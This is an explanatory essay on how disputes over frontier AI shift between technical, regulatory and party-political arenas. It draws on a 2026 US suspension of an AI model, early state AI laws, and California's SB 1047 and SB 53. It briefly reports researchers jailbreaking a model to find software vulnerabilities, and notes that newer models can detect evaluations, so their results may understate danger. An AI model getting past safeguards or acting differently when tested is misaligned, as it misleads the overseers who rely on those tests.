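# How public contestation over frontier AI moves between technical, regulatory and party-political arenas

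## What the arenas are and what it means for an issue to be politicised

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them. The boundary moves with each new release. The US government uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear in late July 2026 which models would count.

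Public contestation over frontier AI is the open dispute about how companies may build, test and release these systems, and who gets to decide. It happens in several arenas, meaning settings with their own participants, rules and accepted kinds of argument. In the technical arena, researchers, testers and standards bodies argue from evidence and expertise. In the regulatory arena, agencies, legislatures, courts and organised interests argue over rules and their enforcement. In the party-political arena, parties and candidates compete for votes by taking positions. Disputes often move from one arena to another, and the argument changes as they move.

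### One release, three kinds of argument

One example is the question of whether a company may release a powerful model. On 9 June 2026 the US company Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar the company from giving any foreign national access. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

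The trigger was a technical finding by researchers at Amazon, who had found a "jailbreak", a way past the model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied with its own tests, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In the technical arena, anyone with access to the model and the skill to test it can take part, and a good argument is a result that others can reproduce. Nobody has formal power to decide, and a researcher who loses the argument can only respond with a better test.

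In June the two sides could agree on what the model had done and still disagree about whether it mattered, because the industry had no common scale for how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs and how easily someone could find the technique. All of this is Anthropic's account. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so the government's technical case is hard to judge.

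Regulators and lobbyists argue instead about who has the power to act and what burdens that would impose. Ten days before the ban, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", and developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The 30-day limit came out of bargaining; a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

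The order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, but the order left agencies' existing legal powers, including export control, unchanged. A voluntary scheme and a compulsory shutdown could therefore come within a fortnight of each other.

Losers in the regulatory arena can usually turn to a court, a more senior official or the legislature. The June order gives them little to take to court, since it creates no right enforceable against the government. Anthropic complied with the ban, negotiated, and trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms. It also asked for a different process, one set by statute and "grounded in technical facts". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the outcome differently, writing on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure "alignment" with US interests,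 as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

In the party-political arena, the question becomes which side to support. Anyone who can reach voters can take part, arguments succeed by winning votes or holding a coalition together, voters decide, and the losers can try again at the next election. Release policy entered this arena indirectly. Trump had revoked President Biden's AI safety order within hours of taking office in January 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* describes the later plan for government review as a reversal. The article also recalls that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to bend regulation in its favour and pointed to chief executive Dario Amodei's endorsement of Kamala Harris. That endorsement matters in a party argument, though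 it has no bearing on how serious a jailbreak is or how far export law reaches. Still, an official attacking a company is less party-political than a candidate asking for votes on the release of AI models.

### What politicisation consists of

Politicisation is the process by which a matter becomes an object of public dispute and collective decision. Some theorists define it more widely. For Wiesner (2025), in *Politicisation and Democracy*, marking something as political is enough. Empirical research on the European Union relies mostly on three indicators that are easier to observe: salience, polarisation and the involvement of more actors (Palonen, Wiesner and colleagues, 2019, *Rethinking Politicisation*).

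Salience is the attention an issue receives. Researchers measure it by counting newspaper articles or parliamentary questions, or by asking people what they have heard of. The directive on Fable 5 reached Anthropic at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon, and Fortune had published a story by half past midnight. The recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users drew attention that a few software flaws would not normally get.

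Polarisation is the distance between opinions, usually with fewer people holding views in the middle. Opinions on the pace of AI development are far apart. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter urging the government to "deliberately pace" the technology. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), a commentary in a conservative outlet, mentions the letter but argues that only faster development can meet the threat from Chinese AI.

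Actor expansion is growth in the number and variety of people and groups taking part. The White House gave large AI companies a preview of its review framework but did not publish it. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the preview largely left out open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, and by September a coalition from left and right was demanding the framework's publication.

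Many of the European studies count an issue as politicised only when all three are present, though researchers disagree about how to combine them into one measure. These studies have also often measured polarisation by the distance between parties. That is convenient where parties have already taken sides, but it does not distinguish between wide public attention, sharp disagreement, and disagreement along party lines, each of which can occur without the other two.

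Child abuse gets attention, but nobody defends it. *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones's (1991) proposal for their book on how issues rise and fall in American politics, gave child abuse and drug abuse a chapter called "Politics without Opponents". People disagree only about the remedies. The bargaining over the June order was the reverse case, a conflict without the attention. Officials and lobbyists fought over whether the draft should say 90 days or 14.

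The secrecy of the review framework then drew attention and caused disagreement, but opinion still did not split cleanly along party lines. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised the text in August but had not yet published it. The critics included The Blaze, a conservative outlet, even though the president is a Republican.

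An issue can also divide the parties when few people are following it and the two sides nearly agree. If every Democrat in Congress wanted 30 days of government access and every Republican wanted 25, the split would be entirely partisan, even though the positions were only five days apart and no newspaper covered the vote. Because public concern and partisan division are separate, a poll in which most people say they worry about AI isn't evidence that the parties have divided over it.

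### Why losers look for a bigger audience

*Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, by the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1957), gives the classic account of why disputes grow. Schattschneider argues that when Harry joins a fight between Tom and Dick, he changes it whatever he does, and so does everyone who joins later. The winning side therefore has reason to keep the fight small, because if few enough people are involved, it knows the balance of forces, and so the result, in advance. The losing side has reason to bring more people in. On this account, pressure politics begins when the losers in a private conflict find their position intolerable and appeal to public authority.

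Anthropic's statement of 12 June fits the pattern. Within hours of losing to a government department, the company told its customers its objections and called for a process that only Congress could create. A classified test and an unpublished framework have the opposite effect, because outsiders cannot easily contest a standard they have not read.

Schattschneider offered this as a way of looking at politics and said that no one can prove such a point of view. Nor does it mean that the losing side will win once more people get involved, since newcomers bring their own quarrels. Schattschneider also argued that strong conflicts push weaker ones aside, and the division between the two parties is among the strongest in the United States. If a company appeals to the public over a technical judgement, the public may end up arguing about which party the company sides with.

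Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones turned the idea into a theory of how policy changes. On most issues, a small circle of officials and interest groups who share an understanding of the problem usually makes the policy. Cairney (2011) calls such a circle a policy community in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on the theory. Its members keep others out partly by presenting the subject as dull or technical. When they control both the institutions and the accepted understanding of the problem, they have what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly.

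Groups outside the circle can try to change minds within it. If that fails, they can appeal to the wider public or go venue shopping, which means taking the dispute to another institution where they expect to do better, such as a court, a different congressional committee or a state government. Venue shopping doesn't need a mass audience. The American tobacco settlement changed national policy, but Baumgartner and Jones recount in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* that it came mostly from new legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others then copied. Venue shopping is rarely as calculated as the name suggests, and Cairney describes it as often a matter of trial and error.

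Civilian nuclear power is their fullest example of a closed community opening up. After the Second World War, the promise of cheap electricity gave the technology a very good reputation. Once public attention had moved on, Congress and the public left the details to the industry, the Atomic Energy Commission and a few congressional committees. From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised doubts about safety and pressed them at public hearings on reactor licences. During the 1970s, negative press articles began to outnumber positive ones, more congressional committees took an interest, and the closed community lost its monopoly on policy. Cairney adds that this sort of challenge works best when scientists are already divided, so a dispute in the technical arena can make one elsewhere more likely to succeed. None of this requires the parties to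 take opposite sides, and there are several competing explanations of what does bring them in.

The 2026 review of frontier models resembled a policy community in some ways. It had few participants, a classified test and a text that outsiders could not read. But the public row over Fable 5 showed that it lacked the shared understanding that holds such a community together. The review was also very new. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argued that critics were wrong to suspect the government of hiding a method, because the government had not yet developed much of one.

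### Where the arenas overlap

A legislature belongs to both the regulatory and party-political arenas, because its members write rules and also belong to competing parties. Executive documents can be just as mixed. The June order sets up a technical benchmark, but its opening paragraph credits Trump with removing the constraints that "the prior administration" placed on AI developers. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), a party body inside Congress, then published a one-page guide to the order that explains which agencies protect national security systems and what AI can now do in a cyberattack.

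What a speaker wants decided and whom the speaker is trying to persuade are therefore better guides to the arena than the institution is. A legislator who argues over the size of a fine or the wording of a definition is working in the regulatory arena. If party leaders tell their members how to vote, or a candidate puts that vote into an advertisement, the dispute has entered the party-political arena. An engineer who presents test results to a committee is making a technical argument in a regulatory setting, and the committee may accept every figure and still vote the other way. *Politics and policy of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulnicane and Erkkilä, 2023) concludes that expertise alone cannot settle AI policy, because values and interests are also at stake.

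Some events belong to both the regulatory and the party-political arena. For example, a bill that passes on a straight party vote creates a new rule and is also part of the conflict between parties. But if a bill passes with votes from both sides after months of lobbying, it may have been fiercely contested without the parties ever competing over it.

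## The first state laws on AI, 2019 to 2022

Several American states passed laws on AI before either party had much of a position on it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines why some of these laws won support from both parties while others split legislators along party lines. The laws covered tools that do one job, such as scoring a defendant or a job applicant, rather than frontier models. But they show how legislators handle a new technology when they have no party cue, meaning a signal from their leaders about which side to take.

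State legislatures approved 19 measures on AI between 2019 and 2022. Most promoted the technology, built up expertise or set up a body to study it, but six imposed rules. Researchers went through the hearings, testimony and votes behind laws that had passed, and examined five of the six as four cases. They left out the sixth, Alabama's law on facial recognition, partly because they could not get enough of the record. In December 2021 they also emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%.

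One reason to study enacted laws is that they leave fuller records than failed bills. But this excludes bills killed by party conflict, so the four cases may make early AI policy look more harmonious than it was.

Jacobson and colleagues trace party conflict to four "partisan triggers": how a bill's backers define the problem, which policy tool they choose, which stakeholders take part, and which policy field the bill falls into. Each can set off a party split or help avoid one, depending on the choice.

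### Idaho drops its test for bias

Courts in many states use pretrial risk assessment tools. A typical tool takes about ten facts about an arrested person, such as age and previous convictions, and estimates how likely that person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. The judge can use this estimate when setting bail. In February 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican in the Idaho House, and Cherie Buckner-Webb, a Democratic state senator, proposed to regulate these tools. Their concern at that point was racial bias. KTVB's *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment* quotes Chaney as saying that left and right could find common ground on the issue.

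As introduced, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) would have banned any tool until formal tests had shown it to be "free of bias". To pass the tests, a tool had to predict equally well for people in legally protected classes and for everyone else, with its error rate balanced between the two groups.

At the committee hearing, Representative Hartgen disputed that the tools were biased. Mark Manweiler, who spoke for the state's criminal defence lawyers, argued instead that cash bail was already unfair to people without money, and that the bill would delay the reform meant to replace it for the sake of "a theoretical potential problem". Chaney responded that, whatever one thought about bias, nobody could see how much weight a tool gave to each factor.

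The bill narrowly passed out of committee, and legislators then removed the bias test. Chaney told the news site MuckRock that the committee had become "bogged down" in how to validate bias or its absence (*Idaho transparency bill would increase public access to pretrial risk tools*). In his own article, *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* (2019), he wrote more bluntly that the biggest pushback came when it emerged that the tools could not pass the test and would have to be dropped.

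The final version, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), opens the data and records behind a tool to public inspection and lets defendants review how their own score was calculated. Developers may not use trade secrecy to withhold the material in court. According to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (2019), the House passed the amended bill 66 to 2, with Hartgen in favour. The Senate then approved it 33 to 0, and the House gave final approval 60 to 0.

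Jacobson and colleagues use Idaho to illustrate the first trigger, problem definition. In their reading, secret algorithms were a new problem on which neither party had a record, while racial bias tied the bill to an old argument on which both parties had one. This reading is reasonable but incomplete, because a Republican had put his name to the racial-bias version, and much of the resistance came from defence lawyers and from the difficulty of the test.

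Money also mattered, because bail insurers lose business when courts release people without bail, and the risk tools made that easier. Jeff Clayton, who runs their trade group, the American Bail Coalition, helped to draft and amend the bill and told the committee that transparency was its most important part. Yet in JURIST's *The Black Box of Bail Algorithms* (2019), a commentary published ten days after the House had passed the bill without the bias test, he still praised it for requiring algorithms to be free of bias.

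According to Chaney, many legislators warmed to the bill when they heard of a plan to abolish the constitutional right to bail in Idaho and rely on the tools instead. He had expected the tools' owners to fight for their trade secrets, but Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind one of the most common tools, endorsed the proposal. Groups that seldom agree also backed it. The ACLU of Idaho supported the bill and asked for a stronger one in *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019). Haunschild (2019), writing for the free-market Idaho Freedom Foundation, rated it favourably in *House Bill 118* because it increased public access to information.

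### Illinois moves from notice to reporting

Jaime Andrade, a Democrat in the Illinois House, learned in a graduate class on data analytics that employers were using AI to judge job applicants' facial expressions. His Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act of 2019 requires employers to tell applicants that AI may assess their video interview, explain how the AI works and get their consent. Republicans readily accepted the bill, and one of them, Representative Davidsmeyer, called it a "good, you know, personal protection bill" during the floor debate.

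The sharpest criticism came from Mary Flowers, a Chicago Democrat from Andrade's own party, who argued that a consent form would give employers cover to use a discriminatory system. "You're giving them a way out," she said, as TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing* reports. Business groups had fewer objections. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce got the Senate to soften the bill so that employers had to delete videos only when an applicant asked, and HireVue, a leading seller of the software, supported the law. The House passed the bill by 101 to 3. In the Senate, 39 Democrats and 19 Republicans voted for it and none against, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2019).

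Two years later Andrade returned with an amendment, House Bill 53. It applied to employers that let AI alone decide who gets an in-person interview. They would have to report the race and ethnicity of the people the system selected and rejected, and a state department would check the figures for racial bias. The amendment set no penalty, and a Republican, Keith Wheeler, defended it in committee as "dipping our toe in the water". Other legislators thought even reporting was too much to ask of small businesses.

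This is the paper's main example of the second trigger, the policy tool. Legislators who would accept a notice to applicants might not accept a report to the government, even though both rules concerned the same software. But the problem had also changed, from applicants' right to know to racial bias, so the case cannot show how much of the opposition was to the policy tool.

There was also little opposition, although Jacobson and colleagues describe an "emerging partisan divide". The amendment passed the House 112 to 5 on the consent calendar, a fast track for bills that members expect to be uncontroversial. Davidsmeyer voted against it and Flowers voted for it, according to FastDemocracy's *Video Interview Demographic* (2021). The Senate was more divided. No senator had opposed the 2019 bill, but 11 voted against the amendment and 43 for it, according to LegiScan's *IL HB0053* (2021).

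### Two votes in Colorado

Colorado's 2021 law on insurance passed on a straight party vote, unlike the Illinois law. It bars insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other characteristics. Insurers would test their own systems and report the results.

Race was central to the case for the bill. Kuwik (2021), in *Restrict Insurers' Use of External Consumer Data*, told a Senate committee that lenders refuse Black adults credit more often than white adults, and that those refused end up with costlier loans, default more often and so have lower credit scores. On this reasoning, an insurer that uses credit data can disadvantage Black customers without asking about race. Opponents questioned how much racial bias there was in insurance and whether AI had anything to do with it, and they preferred to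 leave the remedy to the market.

Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against the bill or asked for drastic changes, while 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in support. No academics testified. All 25 sponsors were Democrats, and LegiScan's *CO SB169* (2021) records final votes of 41 to 23 in the House and 19 to 13 in the Senate.

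The following year the same legislature took up facial recognition. Jacobson and colleagues describe the resulting law as a pause on new purchases by police and public schools, with interim rules and a working group to design permanent ones. The law was stricter than asking insurers to test themselves, yet it won Republican votes, including some from vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

The researchers begin their explanation with the third trigger, stakeholders. Academics were the largest group of witnesses on facial recognition, and all six supported the restrictions. Only two witnesses spoke against the bill, one from the Security Industry Association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company founded in 2017 with little experience of lobbying. The police used the technology, but a representative of the state's police chiefs favoured a pause until there were rules and reliable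 guidance, while the head of an information-sharing body for law enforcement thought it could improve public safety under a reasonable policy. Republicans who wanted to back the technology's users therefore had no single position to support, whereas in the insurance fight the users had been united against the bill.

The fourth trigger is the policy field. Each field has its own established groups, favoured remedies and party positions, and all of these can carry over to a bill on AI. Democrats had long wanted more insurance regulation and Republicans less. Policing is at least as divisive, but the facial recognition bill also covered schools, and Jacobson and colleagues think this made the parties hold less firmly to their usual positions on crime.

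They call this subsystem shopping, which means attaching a new issue to whichever policy field gives it the best chance of success. Venue shopping, by contrast, means changing which institution decides. AI is well suited to subsystem shopping because it is used in so many fields and had no settled policy field of its own.

When Idaho legislators considered a bill to regulate bail tools, a witness from the ACLU told them about a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in decisions on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The story interested members who had opposed regulating the tools, because it made the bill look like a check on government by computer, a problem that extended beyond criminal justice.

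Colorado is the study's best comparison because its two votes came a year apart. But the bills differed in almost every factor that matters in the theory. One covered private companies and the other public bodies, and they also differed in policy field, witnesses and the prominence of race. The comparison therefore shows that a strict rule need not drive Republicans away, but not which of the other differences won them over.

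### Where legislators agreed in the survey

About 65% of the legislators surveyed said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 96% agreed that AI needed careful management. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans picked the statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over the statement that they would not be too hard to address.

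The parties differed more on what the government should do. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans preferred the government to monitor and encourage companies without formal rules, and 8% would have left companies to regulate themselves. Republicans also gave much more weight to private companies' views than Democrats did. But on specific ethics or security questions, the parties were about equally willing to listen to academics, which fits the facial recognition case.

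Opinion on particular uses of AI varied even more. The table shows the share of legislators in each party who thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Policing | 51% | 18% |
| Automating work | 30% | 18% |
| Personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

These percentages come from a small sample. A third of the respondents were Democrats, so 51% of Democrats is about 22 legislators. The gaps between the parties on policing and weapons are large enough to be credible despite the sample size, but the findings of agreement are less certain because a survey this small would not reliably detect a modest difference. Republicans were somewhat overrepresented, and nobody from California or Texas took part. Legislators who answer an email about AI may also be more interested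 in it than those who don't.

The question's wording may have widened the gap on policing. It mentioned civil rights groups' view that predictive systems increase arrests in minority neighbourhoods, a subject that had already caused trouble in the Illinois and Colorado debates. Jacobson and colleagues also cite research on the general public in which Democrats were more willing than Republicans to support police use of AI, despite trusting the police less, so the split among legislators may not have existed among voters.

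### Agreement that may not last

Jacobson and colleagues warn that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which both parties vote for a weak rule while disagreeing about what should follow. A Republican might support a notice requirement because it imposes little burden, implies that the technology is acceptable and may prevent stricter rules. A Democrat might support it as the most that can pass for now and a first step towards stricter rules.

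The researchers infer these motives, which legislators rarely state so plainly. In Illinois, Davidsmeyer liked the notice rule but voted against the reporting rule, and Flowers did the reverse. Andrade later backed a bill to ban employers from using AI to discriminate, which the Illinois House Democrats promoted as a safeguard for workers. Still, most members of the Illinois House voted for both the 2019 law and the 2021 amendment, so the consensus had weakened only slightly by then.

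In Idaho the disagreement stayed hidden because the final law does not specify what should happen if public inspection finds that a tool is biased, so legislators could vote for transparency without settling that question. Even the sponsor, Chaney, seems to have been undecided. He said he would rather lose the tools than use biased ones, according to MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, but in his own article he wrote that eliminating them would not be a good outcome and that research might improve them.

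The companies that built the technology put up little resistance in any of these states. Arnold Ventures and HireVue supported the laws that affected them, the insurance fight was mainly against companies that used AI, and Clearview was inexperienced and nearly alone. These cases are therefore a limited guide to frontier AI, where a bill may place duties directly on some of the richest companies in the world. Jacobson and colleagues expected bipartisan deals to become harder as developers learned to lobby, and thought developers' efforts had already become more coordinated.

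## California's frontier AI bills, 2024 and 2025

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who later ran for Congress, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have put duties directly on the companies that build frontier models. The bill passed both chambers of the California legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. He asked a group of academics to study the question, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which cited their work.

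### What SB 1047 required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds.

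Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely and publish a safety plan with trade secrets removed. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or help cause a "critical harm". The bill's examples included a chemical, biological or nuclear attack with mass casualties, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. They also included a disaster on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a crime.

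The strictest rule barred a company from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Each developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. The maximum first penalty for the cheapest newly trained model covered by the bill was therefore about $10 million.

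Legislators amended the bill ten times. The first version would have had developers decide whether a model qualified for a "positive safety determination". Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains that this meant a reasonable belief that the model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one. The final version dropped this test and asked developers to take "reasonable care", a standard courts already apply in negligence cases. Anthropic had pressed for some of the August changes, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

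### Divided Democrats and a divided industry

The Senate passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May 2024. In late August the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* records that five Democrats on a Senate committee voted for the bill in May, while the committee's two Republicans did not vote. The three Republicans on an Assembly committee also did not vote in June, according to Open States.

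In the Assembly, 46 Democrats and two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for the bill. The other 16 of the chamber's 62 Democrats voted against their own party's bill or did not vote. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly, so a united Democratic Party could have overridden Newsom without Republican help.

By then the bill had split the AI industry and drawn criticism from prominent Democrats, as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, publicly opposed it. OpenAI argued that it would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California" (quoted in Linklaters' *A delicate balance*), and the Chamber of Commerce urged a veto. But Elon Musk, who owned a frontier AI company, supported it. Among researchers, Geoffrey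 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, wrote that it would harm American innovation.

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would write the large companies' existing commitments into law, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. There are good reasons to do this. A company that has promised to test its models carefully will be tempted to cut testing short when a rival is about to release its own, and a legal duty on both removes that temptation. Waiting for proof of danger is also a poor plan if the first proof could be a mass-casualty attack. Most of the burden would have fallen on companies that could afford to spend $100 million training a single model.

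Opponents pointed out that the maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything others will do with it, especially if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then copy and retrain the model, and the maker cannot recall it. SB 1047 would still have required the maker to consider the risk from many of these retrained copies before releasing the original. A cautious company might have stopped publishing weights, which would have hurt universities and start-ups that depend on free models.

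Supporters could reply that the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, and that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. But the two sides also disagreed about what a law should regulate. Supporters thought some models were dangerous enough to need their own rules, while many opponents thought the law should deal with harmful uses.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI systems and their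 capabilities were heading.

His first objection, that small models can be dangerous, implies that the bill covered too few models, while his second, that only high-risk uses matter, implies that it covered too many uses. A law that met both objections would regulate dangerous uses of models of every size, and it could reach far more companies than SB 1047 would have.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he also noted in his message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which gave him a reason to worry about driving them away.

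The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That understates the bill's ban on risky releases, but it fairly describes the law California passed a year later.

### The expert group

The dispute then moved into the technical arena. Newsom asked Li to lead a working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (a think tank), and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Li was an awkward choice for a neutral role because she had opposed SB 1047 and, as Fortune (2024) reported, ran an AI start-up that had raised $230 million.

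The group consulted more widely than that choice suggests. Bengio was among the outside reviewers of its draft, which appeared in March 2025 and drew more than 60 responses. Academia, business and civil society each accounted for at least a quarter of them. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), that June and said they were not arguing for or against any particular bill.

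Bommasani and colleagues relied largely on an international report by 96 experts, which Bengio had led, for the abilities and dangers of AI, and added what companies had disclosed about newer models. They ran no experiments of their own. They also looked for lessons in other industries, including tobacco and oil, where companies had kept evidence of harm in their own files while stressing doubt in public, and concluded that outsiders need to be able to check a company's safety claims.

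Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, and the group interpreted that phrase broadly. It argued that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. On this view, forecasts and models count as evidence alongside past harm, so a legislature can act before harm has happened.

Most of the group's recommendations were meant to make more information available about AI companies and their models. The group said that companies should disclose their safety practices and tests, that employees who report dangers should have legal protection, and that outside researchers should be able to test models without risking a ban or a lawsuit. It also said that developers should report serious incidents and that users should be able to report them too. The group had found that companies disclosed little. On one index, 14 developers averaged 31% for openness about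 their measures to reduce risk and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society.

Bommasani and colleagues partly supported Newsom's complaint about size. They advised against relying on computing power alone, because it shows little about how people use a model and technical progress quickly makes any fixed threshold out of date. But they thought it could be an easy first filter, because a company can estimate it before training starts. They also warned against the usual measures of company size, because a small firm can build an influential model, as DeepSeek had done in China. They argued that tests of dangerous abilities would work better, but it was still unclear which tests were trustworthy enough.

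The group reported more evidence on how dangerous the models were, but experts still disagreed. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Newer models could often detect tests, so the results might understate the danger. Some experts still thought serious harm from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks or loss of control was decades away, while others thought it could come within months.

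### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, two months before the group published its draft. The final law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), kept some of SB 1047's mechanisms but removed its ban.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | More than 10^26 operations |
| Companies covered | Any developer of such a model | Any developer, but most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
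| Safety plan | Had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Company sets its own standards, publishes them and must follow them |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
| Full shutdown | Developer had to be able to carry one out | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year | None, but large developers must disclose the role of outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
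| Highest fine on a developer | 10% of training compute costs, or 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million per violation |
| State oversight | New nine-member board | Existing agencies |

Both bills also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

The most important change from SB 1047 to SB 53 was that developers now set their own safety standard. SB 1047 would have let a court find a company's precautions unreasonable. SB 53 requires a large developer to write a plan describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state can fine the company for breaking its own plan, but the law sets no minimum level of safety that the plan must meet.

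The fines are also small, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face one. But SB 53 is easier to enforce in one respect, because the attorney general can seek a fine without showing that anyone was hurt or in danger. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

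The Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, with votes from Republicans who had abstained on SB 1047. That vote makes the law look less divisive than it was, because the Assembly added the disclosure rules later (Senate Rules Committee, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). When the bill returned to the Senate in September, senators approved it by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*), almost the same margin as for SB 1047.

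Support had grown in the Assembly. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 members in favour, 11 more than in 2024. The 59 included Diane Dixon, one of the Republicans who had not voted on SB 1047 in committee.

The California Democratic Party, the state's main labour federation and Anthropic backed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed it. Some of their arguments had hardly changed since 2024. Chamber of Progress, an industry association, argued that an earlier draft defined catastrophic risk too vaguely and that the law should be based on what a model can do and how people use it, rather than on what it cost to train.

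Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In its first year, outsiders could read the safety plans and model reports that companies published, but not what companies told the state, because incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first anonymised summaries are due in 2027, so there are no official figures yet on how many incidents developers have reported. A federal law could also override California's, and some politicians in Washington want to pass one.

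### Did the experts make the law possible?

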